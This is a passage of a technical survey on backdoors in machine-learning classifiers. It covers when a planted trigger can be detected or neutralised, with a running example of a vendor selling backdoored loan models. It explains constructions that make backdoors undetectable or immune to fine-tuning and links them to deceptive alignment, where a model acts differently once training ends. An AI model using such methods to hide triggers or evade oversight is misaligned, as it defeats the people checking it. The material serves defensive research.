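Without the oracle, the functions would need a table of 2²ⁿ bits, which no efficient program can store. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which efficient programs can compute from a short key, would also work. A proof would have to cover the case where two keys give nearly the same function, since an attacker could then switch between them.

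### Checking the depth of a leaf

Decision trees are a more natural example. A tree tests one feature at a time, and each answer leads to another test or to a leaf with a label. Let the depth of a leaf be the number of different features on the path to it. If all inputs are equally likely, an input reaches a given leaf of depth t with probability 2⁻ᵗ.

The defender runs the tree once on the input she received and rejects if the leaf is too deep. She doesn't draw any samples from D.

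To see why this works, suppose that x* reaches a leaf of depth a in the original tree f and a leaf of depth b in the backdoored tree f*. An input that agrees with x* on every feature tested along the two paths reaches both leaves. There are at most a + b such features, so the probability of these inputs is at least 2^−(a+b). On every one of them, f gives the label f(x*) and f* gives the opposite label. The two trees may disagree with probability at most ε, so

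2^−(a+b) ≤ ε.

Suppose the trees have at most 1,000 leaves and ε = 2⁻⁴⁰. Then the depths of the two leaves, a and b, add up to at least 40, so at least one of them is 20 or more. The defender rejects any input that reaches a leaf at depth 20 or more.

In the honest tree, each leaf of depth 20 or more has probability at most 2⁻²⁰. There are at most 1,000 of them, so a random input reaches one with probability at most 1,000/2²⁰, which is below 0.1%. This limits false alarms. It also limits missed triggers, because x* is drawn at random and so almost always reaches a leaf of depth 19 or less in f. When it does, it must reach a leaf of depth at least 21 in f*, so the defender rejects it. In general, for trees with at most s leaves, the defender wins with this method with probability at least 1 − δ if ε is below δ²/s².

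The random draw matters only because a few inputs reach deep leaves in the honest tree. An attacker who could choose one of these inputs as the trigger might remove the exception for it, and the trigger would reach a shallow leaf. For every input that reaches a leaf of depth 19 or less in the honest tree, the defence works even if the attacker chose the trigger.

A 1-decision list is a tree in which one answer to each test leads straight to a leaf. If no feature appears twice, the depth of a leaf is the number of tests an input goes through to reach it. Under uniform inputs, only one input in 524,288 goes through 20 or more tests, however long the list is. The earlier list approves only applications with a secret 100-bit code and refuses all others. An application with the code goes through all 100 tests, so the defender rejects it without knowing that the code was secret.

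Christiano and colleagues say they know of no efficient algorithm for learning polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can learn them if it can choose its own inputs, and the defender can allow this because she can run the tree on any input. Each chosen input is individually uniformly random, so it hits an altered label with probability at most ε. The defender could therefore also relearn the tree, but this would take at least linearly many evaluations, while the depth check takes one.

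*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) concludes that, for general distributions, learning from queries, where the learner chooses the inputs, is at most a constant factor faster than learning from random samples. For suitable distributions, the speedup may be large. For example, a parity function outputs whether an odd number of the features in a secret subset equal 1. Cryptographers widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn such functions from random examples with noisy labels, but the Goldreich–Levin algorithm learns them easily from queries.

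The depth check relies on inputs being uniformly distributed. In the bank's data, nobody requests an amount with cents, so putting the rule "if x₃ = 1, approve" at the top of the list doesn't change any ordinary decisions. Its leaf has depth only 1, so the defender would accept every trigger that uses it.

She could instead estimate how often ordinary customers reach each leaf. This would expose the cents rule but miss the fee-waiver backdoor, which any student can use by also ticking "retired". That student's form reaches the rule for retired people in the delivered list, but would reach the rule for students in the honest one. Ordinary customers often use both rules, but the rules overlap only on forms with both boxes ticked, which ordinary customers never submit. If the features were independent, two common rules would also overlap often, and the proof relies on this. Christiano and colleagues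 suspect that similar fast checks exist for other functions that are constant on simple regions, perhaps even when inputs are not uniform.

### Why no efficient defence exists for circuits

A Boolean circuit combines yes-or-no inputs with AND, OR and NOT gates. Circuits of polynomial size are about as expressive as neural networks. Christiano and colleagues prove, under two cryptographic assumptions, that the class of polynomial-size circuits is not efficiently defendable.

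One assumption is that one-way functions exist, which is enough to build a puncturable pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function has a secret key K, and its outputs look random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the owner of K can produce a punctured key for any chosen input. The punctured key gives the right output on every other input, but its holder can't predict the output at the chosen input noticeably better than by guessing.

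The other assumption is that indistinguishability obfuscation exists. This is the scrambling method used to produce the obfuscated networks described earlier. Jain, Lin and Sahai constructed such a method in 2021 from well-studied hardness assumptions.

Let D be uniform. The attacker picks a random key K, and his original function f is a scrambled program that computes the pseudorandom function with K. When he learns the trigger x*, he punctures K at x* and writes a new program that outputs a stored value on x*, the opposite of the correct label, and uses the punctured key on all other inputs. The backdoored function f* is the scrambled version of this program, and it differs from f only on x*, one of 2ⁿ inputs.

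The proof moves from the honest case to the backdoored case in small steps, none of which an efficient defender can notice:

1. Start with f and an ordinary random input. Replace the input with x*. This changes nothing, because x* is also a random input and f doesn't depend on it.
2. Replace f with a scrambled program g that uses the punctured key and stores the correct label for x*. The functions f and g give the same output on every input, so anyone who could tell them apart would break the obfuscation. The attacker pads the original program so that the lengths match.
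3. Replace g with f*, which stores the wrong label. To notice this, the defender would have to know which label is correct at x*, and the punctured key doesn't allow her to predict it.

A polynomial-time defender who won noticeably more than half of the games would therefore break either the obfuscation or the pseudorandom function.

Without the time limit, the defender would win almost every time, because she has all the information she needs and lacks only an efficient way to use it. If each circuit is described by a million bits, the class contains at most 2^1,000,000 functions, so its VC dimension is at most a million. With n = 100 and ε = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the bound 15dε from the previous section is about 10⁻²³.

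The attack requires an original function whose label at x* is unpredictable, because a defender who could predict that label could recognise the trigger by comparing it with the delivered classifier's label. A bank is unlikely to buy a classifier that decides every loan by something like a coin toss, but it might accept one that breaks ties between borderline applicants this way. The same proof shows that Snoogle could then sell the borderline decisions. Snoogle would have to write the tie-breaking rule directly into the program. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* argues that pseudorandom functions are too hard to learn for poisoned labels to install them.

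Triggers for the signature-based backdoor are easier to recognise at run time if the malicious trainer hasn't obfuscated the signature check. A defender who finds the check in the model can run it on each input and reject any input with a valid signature.

### Formulas and shallow circuits

Christiano and colleagues leave open whether circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of gates grows only in proportion to log n, are efficiently defendable. These circuits compute the same functions as Boolean formulas of polynomial size. Unlike the earlier examples, they are a candidate for a natural class that an efficient defender can protect but no efficient algorithm can learn.

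Servedio explains why learning this class is hard. Let N be the product of two large secret primes of a suitable kind. Anyone can cube a number modulo N, but nobody knows an efficient way to recover the number from its cube without the factors of N. The function to learn is the cube root modulo N. Examples don't help, because anyone can make them by picking a number and cubing it, so a successful learner would break the cryptography. The input also includes repeated squares of the number whose root is wanted, so that a circuit of logarithmic depth can compute the root. These squares don't help the learner, because she could have calculated them herself.

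*Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) shows, again under cryptographic assumptions, that general formulas cannot be relearned efficiently even if the defender can run f′ on inputs of her choice. With these queries, an efficient algorithm still cannot predict the formulas' labels even slightly better than guessing.

This doesn't settle whether the class is defendable, as the random functions show. The impossibility proof for circuits also doesn't carry over directly, because it would need scrambled programs that are shallow circuits. The question appears to be open as of October 2026.

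### Reading the mechanism

Christiano and colleagues call a defence mechanistic if it uses the way a function computes its output on the suspicious input. The depth check is an example, since it only follows that input's path through the tree. For a formula, the defender might look at the values entering each gate and reject the input if some gate receives a combination that would be very rare on random inputs.

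Thomas Read found a formula that defeats this check. The original function is "x₄ and x₃", and the backdoored version for four features is

((x₁ or (x₄ and x₂)) and x₂ or (x₄ and x₃)) and x₃,

where "and" takes precedence over "or". This simplifies to "(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) or (x₄ and x₃)", so it differs from the original only on the input 1110. The same pattern works for n features, and the two functions then disagree on one input in 2ⁿ. Yet on a random input, every gate receives each possible combination of values with probability at least 1/8, so nothing unusual happens at any single gate when the trigger arrives.

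The simplified formula reveals the backdoor. For n features, it contains the term "x₁ and x₂ and … and xₙ₋₁", which is true on the trigger but true on a random input with probability only 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite a formula before checking its gates, but they don't have a general method.

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the problem of detecting when a model reached its output in an abnormal way, and it is broader than backdoor detection. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) says that few methods address this broader problem, although many detect backdoors. Its method tests whether trusted data can account for the model's output, without interpreting the model's internal activations.

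Christiano and colleagues think that mechanistic defences may fare better than relearning against deceptive alignment, the problem that motivated their work. Such a defence might detect the part of the system that recognises the end of training, because this part would be active on a trigger and inactive on most other inputs. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that the analogy is limited by the absence of an attacker, as well as by the random trigger, because ordinary training would produce the deceptive system.

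ARC considers it unlikely that training would produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function, but trained networks are already hard for people to understand. Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game: they can watch the training. In the circuit construction, a defender who knew the original key K could compute the correct label at x* and recognise the trigger immediately. ARC therefore proposes studying games in which the defender sees how the attacker computed the function.

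A researcher at ARC has since described a similar plan, in which developers would monitor training to detect structure as the model acquires it, then use that structure to improve estimates of the model's behaviour. ARC also reports fairly general methods that compete with sampling on several estimation problems, and has launched a contest to improve its estimates for random neural networks.

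## Can a backdoor be neutralised without being found?

A bank that can't tell whether Snoogle's classifier has a backdoor may still be able to use it safely. If the classifier is a decision list, the bank can prune it by deleting every unused rule, regardless of who wrote it. If the classifier has no separate rules to delete, the bank can train a new classifier on its outputs.

### Relearning from the delivered classifier

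The bank draws m fresh inputs from D, labels them with the delivered classifier h′, and trains a new classifier on them with its own program and random numbers. Suppose h′ differs from the clean classifier h only on a region that has zero probability under D. Then, as in the bank's original accuracy check, the labelled inputs have the same distribution as if h had labelled them. The new classifier therefore also has the same distribution as if h had labelled the inputs, so whatever Snoogle put in the region has no effect on it.

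The bank needs inputs from D and an efficient learning algorithm for the class, but it doesn't need correct labels and never has to read h′. For k-decision lists with fixed k, Rivest's greedy algorithm is enough. For a large neural network, relearning brings back the training costs that the bank hired Snoogle to avoid. It can still be worthwhile if the main difficulty is getting labels, for example because the bank has to wait years to see who repays.

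Relearning doesn't provide correct labels outside the support. Suppose Snoogle delivers the AND list for the fee waiver, and the bank uses it to label 00, 01 and 10. All three get "charge", and an honest greedy run on these examples can return either "always charge" or AND. Snoogle can't influence which one the bank gets, but if the bank's program is public and makes no random choices, Snoogle can predict the result and tell its friends.

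Relearning also copies mistakes on ordinary inputs. If h′ wrongly approves everyone from one street and applications from that street are common, the new classifier will probably approve them too.

To save work, the bank might train the delivered network a little further instead of starting again. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this can fail completely. Snoogle can rewrite any network so that it computes the same function but has a gradient of zero for every loss function, which means gradient descent changes none of the weights. The rewritten network has one more layer and is at most a constant factor larger. The backdoor would therefore remain, although a bank that noticed the weights weren't changing would have good reason to be suspicious.

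### When ordinary data include a few triggers

Suppose h′ differs from h with a small positive probability ε. All m labels agree with h with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, so Snoogle's edit can change the probability of any outcome of the new training by at most mε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and m = 10,000, that is 1%. With a million samples, the chance of at least one altered label is about 63%, and a learner that fits every example would also fit any altered label.

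The bank can instead use the vote from Christiano and colleagues' game and act on the majority's label, without comparing it with the delivered classifier's label. Their bound still applies only to random triggers.

Relearning and voting both require a clean classifier that agrees with h′ almost everywhere, so neither argument covers the random Fourier features backdoor.

### Making the attacker's choice irrelevant

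*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* defines a backdoor broadly, as any malicious way of choosing among the many functions that have low error under D. For a defence to be secure, the defender's output must follow almost exactly a "canonical" distribution of clean models, which is fixed for each D, whichever low-error function the attacker delivers. The output must also be accurate, and producing it must take fewer resources than training from scratch, since otherwise the defender could just ignore the delivered model.

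The defender doesn't have to recover the original function's label, which the run-time defender could not do outside the support. The roles also differ from those in Christiano and colleagues' game. Here the attacker may choose the input to attack, but nature chooses D and the true labels, and these must have a suitable structure. The defender's only assumption about the delivered model is that its error is low, which she can check on samples.

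The method comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, has the program compute x + u and y − u, and then has it add the two answers, which cancels u. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). Repeating this with new values of u and taking the majority answer almost always gives the right result, even if the program is wrong about x + y itself, and the user never learns where the program fails.

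This works because addition links the answer at one input to the answers at other, random inputs. If the true labels are completely random, no such link exists, and the paper shows that querying the delivered model then helps little more than having ordinary labelled samples.

### Truths made of a few heavy parities

The paper's first construction produces a complete new classifier. Let each feature be 1 or −1, with all inputs equally likely. A parity is the product of the features in some set, and every function is a weighted sum of parities. For example, if 1 means "true" and −1 means "false", the AND of two features is

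−½ + ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₁x₂.

A function is τ-heavy if every nonzero weight is at least τ in absolute value. The AND function is ½-heavy, and a decision tree of depth d is 2^(1−d)-heavy.

Let h be a τ-heavy function close to the true labels, and let f be the function that Snoogle delivers. Each has a mean squared error of at most (τ/6)².

1. Because f and h are both close to the truth, they are close to each other, and no weight of f differs from the corresponding weight of h by more than τ/3.
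2. Parities that appear in h therefore have weights of at least 2τ/3 in f, while all others have weights of at most τ/3. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm queries f and lists the parities with large weights. With high probability, this list contains exactly the parities in h, whatever f is.
3. The defender discards f and estimates the weight of each listed parity from fresh samples with correct labels.

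Snoogle could influence the result only through the list, and h alone determines the list.

This removes the secret 100-bit code from the earlier decision list. Suppose the truth is "refuse everyone", which is a constant and so has only one non-zero weight. Approving the secret code gives every other parity a weight of 2⁻⁹⁹ or −2⁻⁹⁹, which is far too small for the algorithm to list. The new classifier refuses everyone, including people who enter the code, and the bank still doesn't know the code.

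The number of queries is polynomial in n, 1/τ and a security parameter s, which controls the chance of failure. The number of labelled samples is proportional to

(s + log(1/τ)) / (τ²(ε₁ − ε₀)),

where ε₀ is the error allowed in the delivered function and ε₁ the error allowed in the new one. For decision trees of depth log n, the whole procedure takes polynomial time. The standard method of learning such trees from random samples takes time of about n^(log n), and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. An untrusted model can therefore save the bank a great deal of work.

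However, the model has to be extremely accurate. For yes-or-no labels, the theorem requires an error rate of at most (τ/12)², which is one in 2,304 for trees of depth 3 and one in 38 million for trees of depth 10. The paper says that checking the model's accuracy takes few resources, but confirming the error rate for depth 10 would take tens of millions of labelled examples. Some limit of this kind seems necessary for the method, because if the allowed squared error were τ², Snoogle could leave one parity out of f, and the new classifier would depend on which one.

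The theorem also requires uniformly distributed inputs, so no input has probability zero. It doesn't cover a bank whose customers never ask for cents.

### Extending a line to the suspicious input

The second construction corrects the model's answer on one input at a time. Suppose Snoogle's model sets interest rates instead of approving loans. The true rate is close to a linear function of n numerical features, and applications are spread uniformly over a convex region. To find the rate for an application x*, the bank proceeds as follows:

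1. It picks a random point x in the region and draws the line segment from x* through x to the region's boundary.
2. It picks a second point x′ on the segment, at distance r from x* with density nrⁿ⁻¹/tⁿ, where t is the length of the segment.
3. It asks the model for the rates at x and x′ and extends the straight line through the two answers back to x*.
4. It repeats this many times, discards pairs that are too close together, and takes the median.

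The density in step 2 makes x′ uniformly distributed over the whole region, just like x. Picking x′ uniformly along the segment would put too many points near x*. In a ball centred at x*, for example, half of them would lie within half the radius, in a core that contains only a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the volume. Snoogle could corrupt the model throughout this core with almost no effect on its measured error, and so spoil half of the bank's queries. With the correct density, both points look like ordinary applications, and the model is probably right about each even if Snoogle built the backdoor around x*.

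The number of queries depends only on how certain the bank wants to be, not on n, and the bank needs no labelled data. Learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of samples at least proportional to n. But the bank loses precision. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its boundary, so x and x′ are usually much closer to each other than to x*, and extending the line magnifies small errors by a factor of about n. If the delivered model and some linear function are both within δ/(20n) of the truth on at least 99% of inputs, the corrected answer is almost certainly within δ of that linear function at every point in the region. With 100 features, a model accurate to 0.001 percentage points yields corrected rates accurate to only 2 percentage points, and Snoogle can still choose where the rate falls within that margin.

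An improved version uses labelled samples to estimate and subtract any systematic error that Snoogle introduced. It assumes that the noise in the true labels isn't malicious. The errors grow by a factor of about n^0.9 instead of n. The corrected rate is right on average, so Snoogle can't sell a rate that is lower in expectation.

If the truth is close to a polynomial of degree d, the bank queries d + 1 points on each line and fits a polynomial in one variable. The number of queries grows only in proportion to d, but errors can grow by a factor of 4(80nd²)ᵈ, which is about 41 million for ten features and degree 2. The paper shows that, in a closely related setting, errors must grow at least as fast as n raised to a multiple of d. For even d, the polynomial (1 − ‖x‖²)^(d/2) equals 1 at the centre of the unit ball, but in high dimensions it is close to 0 almost everywhere else, so answers at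 random points hardly distinguish it from the zero polynomial.

### Averaging over nearby inputs

The 2022 paper on undetectable backdoors proposes a simpler remedy for models whose scores lie between −1 and 1. The bank adds normal noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the input, evaluates the model h, and averages the scores over many repetitions. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the averaged score h̃ satisfies

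|h̃(x) − h̃(x′)| ≤ (e√2/σ) · ‖x − x′‖.

This holds for every h, however malicious. A trigger much shorter than σ therefore can't change the score by much.

The guarantee that scores stay accurate assumes that the true score changes by at most L per unit of distance and that D is uniform on a set with positive, finite volume. Averaging then raises the mean absolute error by at most 2Lσ√d, where d is the number of coordinates. With d = 10,000, L = 0.001 and σ = 1, the error may rise by as much as 0.2, while the change in score is guaranteed to stay below ¼ only for triggers shorter than about 0.065. A larger σ extends this guarantee to longer triggers but allows more error. If Snoogle knows σ, it can use a trigger longer than the guarantee covers, and error-correcting codes can make its signature backdoor survive noise much smaller than the trigger.

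Averaging is also slow. The bound in the paper requires about 106,000 evaluations to estimate h̃ to within 0.01 with 99% confidence, regardless of the size of the input.

The assumption of positive volume is essential when the data leave a direction unused. If customers always ask for whole dollars, adding noise to the amount introduces cents almost every time. Snoogle's rule "if the amount includes cents, approve" then applies to nearly every evaluation, so the averaged model approves nearly everyone. The bank would notice this on held-out data, and Goldwasser and colleagues recommend checking accuracy after averaging.

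Averaging also doesn't help if the model is wrong on a whole neighbourhood. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* points out that an attacker who targets one customer can corrupt the labels of all inputs close to that customer's. Every noisy copy then gets the wrong label, so the average is wrong too. The line method avoids this by querying points from the whole region.

### Is correcting easier than detecting?

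A bank that can compute the right label can also detect a wrong one by comparing the two. If there are only two labels, a bank that detects a wrong label can correct it by choosing the other. When many answers are acceptable, as in writing a letter, an answer that differs from the bank's own isn't necessarily wrong, so the bank may be able to replace a bad answer with a good one without being able to tell that the original was bad.

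*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) began a theoretical study of this difference for adversarial inputs. The revised version, *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss, 2025), compares two kinds of defence. In both, the defender trains a model and sends it to the attacker with a rule for flagging suspicious inputs. A passive defender must answer the attacker's inputs with that model, while an active defender may use more data or computing time after seeing them. Either defence succeeds if the answers are mostly right or the rule flags the attacker's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

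Under several cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task with many valid answers on which only the active defence works. If training uses about K samples, the active defender needs only about √K more (about 1,000 when K is 1,000,000) to withstand attackers who have about K samples. No passive defender with about K samples can withstand even attackers limited to about √K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Gluch and colleagues also prove a similar separation for running time.

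For classification, they prove that every learnable task has either a passive defence or a single attack that fools all defenders, provided the winning side's resources are roughly the square of the other side's. In all these results, the defender trains the model herself, so the results concern malicious inputs, not planted backdoors.

### Abstaining where consistent functions disagree

Relearning can label inputs outside the support arbitrarily, but the bank can identify the inputs this affects. If two functions in its class fit all the labelled data but disagree on an input, the bank sends that input to a human reviewer. If the data include every ordinary input, these are exactly the inputs whose labels an attacker could have chosen. The bank can even use Snoogle's classifier to label the data, as long as its backdoor has probability zero.

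Suppose the hypothesis class is 1-decision lists. If the labels at 00, 01 and 10 are all 0, "always charge" and AND both fit the labels but disagree at 11, so the bank abstains there. If the labels are those of OR (0, 1 and 1), every consistent list outputs 1 at 11, so the bank can accept that answer.

If the true labeller belongs to the class, a bank that abstains whenever the functions consistent with its records disagree never mislabels an input it does classify. How often it abstains depends on the class. For income thresholds, it abstains only between the highest refused income and the lowest approved one in its records. With m records, this affects on average at most 2 in m + 1 new applicants. For the class of functions that output 1 on a single string, the consistent functions disagree on every unseen string until the bank has seen the one labelled 1. Until that happens, the bank may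 have to abstain on almost everyone, even though this class also has VC dimension 1.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives a guarantee for every class of bounded VC dimension by allowing a small error rate. The learner receives labelled examples from the ordinary distribution and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. Even if an adversary with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the model chooses the whole batch, the learner makes few errors on it and rejects few ordinary inputs. The learner is efficient if empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is efficient.

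A simple procedure shows how VC dimension can be enough. The bank trains a classifier g that fits the labelled examples. It then searches the class for a function that agrees with g on all those examples but disagrees with g on more than 1% of the batch. If it finds one, it sets aside the inputs on which the two disagree and repeats the search on the rest. Each round removes more than 1% of the batch, so there are fewer than 100 rounds. The true labeller also fits the labelled examples, so when the search finds no such function, g's errors on the remaining inputs make up at most 1% of the batch.

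The VC dimension limits the number of ordinary applicants the bank sets aside. Functions that agree on enough random examples rarely disagree on other inputs drawn from D, and the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the VC dimension. If the bank has enough examples to keep each disagreement below 0.01% of ordinary applicants, it sets aside at most 1% of them over 100 rounds.

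Snoogle could still exploit the permitted errors. In a batch of 10,000 applications, 90 customers who add cents to their requests make up less than 1%, so the search may miss them and all 90 may get their loans. Lowering the threshold to 0.1% would let at most ten through. But the search could then take up to 1,000 rounds, and with the same amount of labelled data, the bank might have to set aside as many as 10% of its ordinary applicants.
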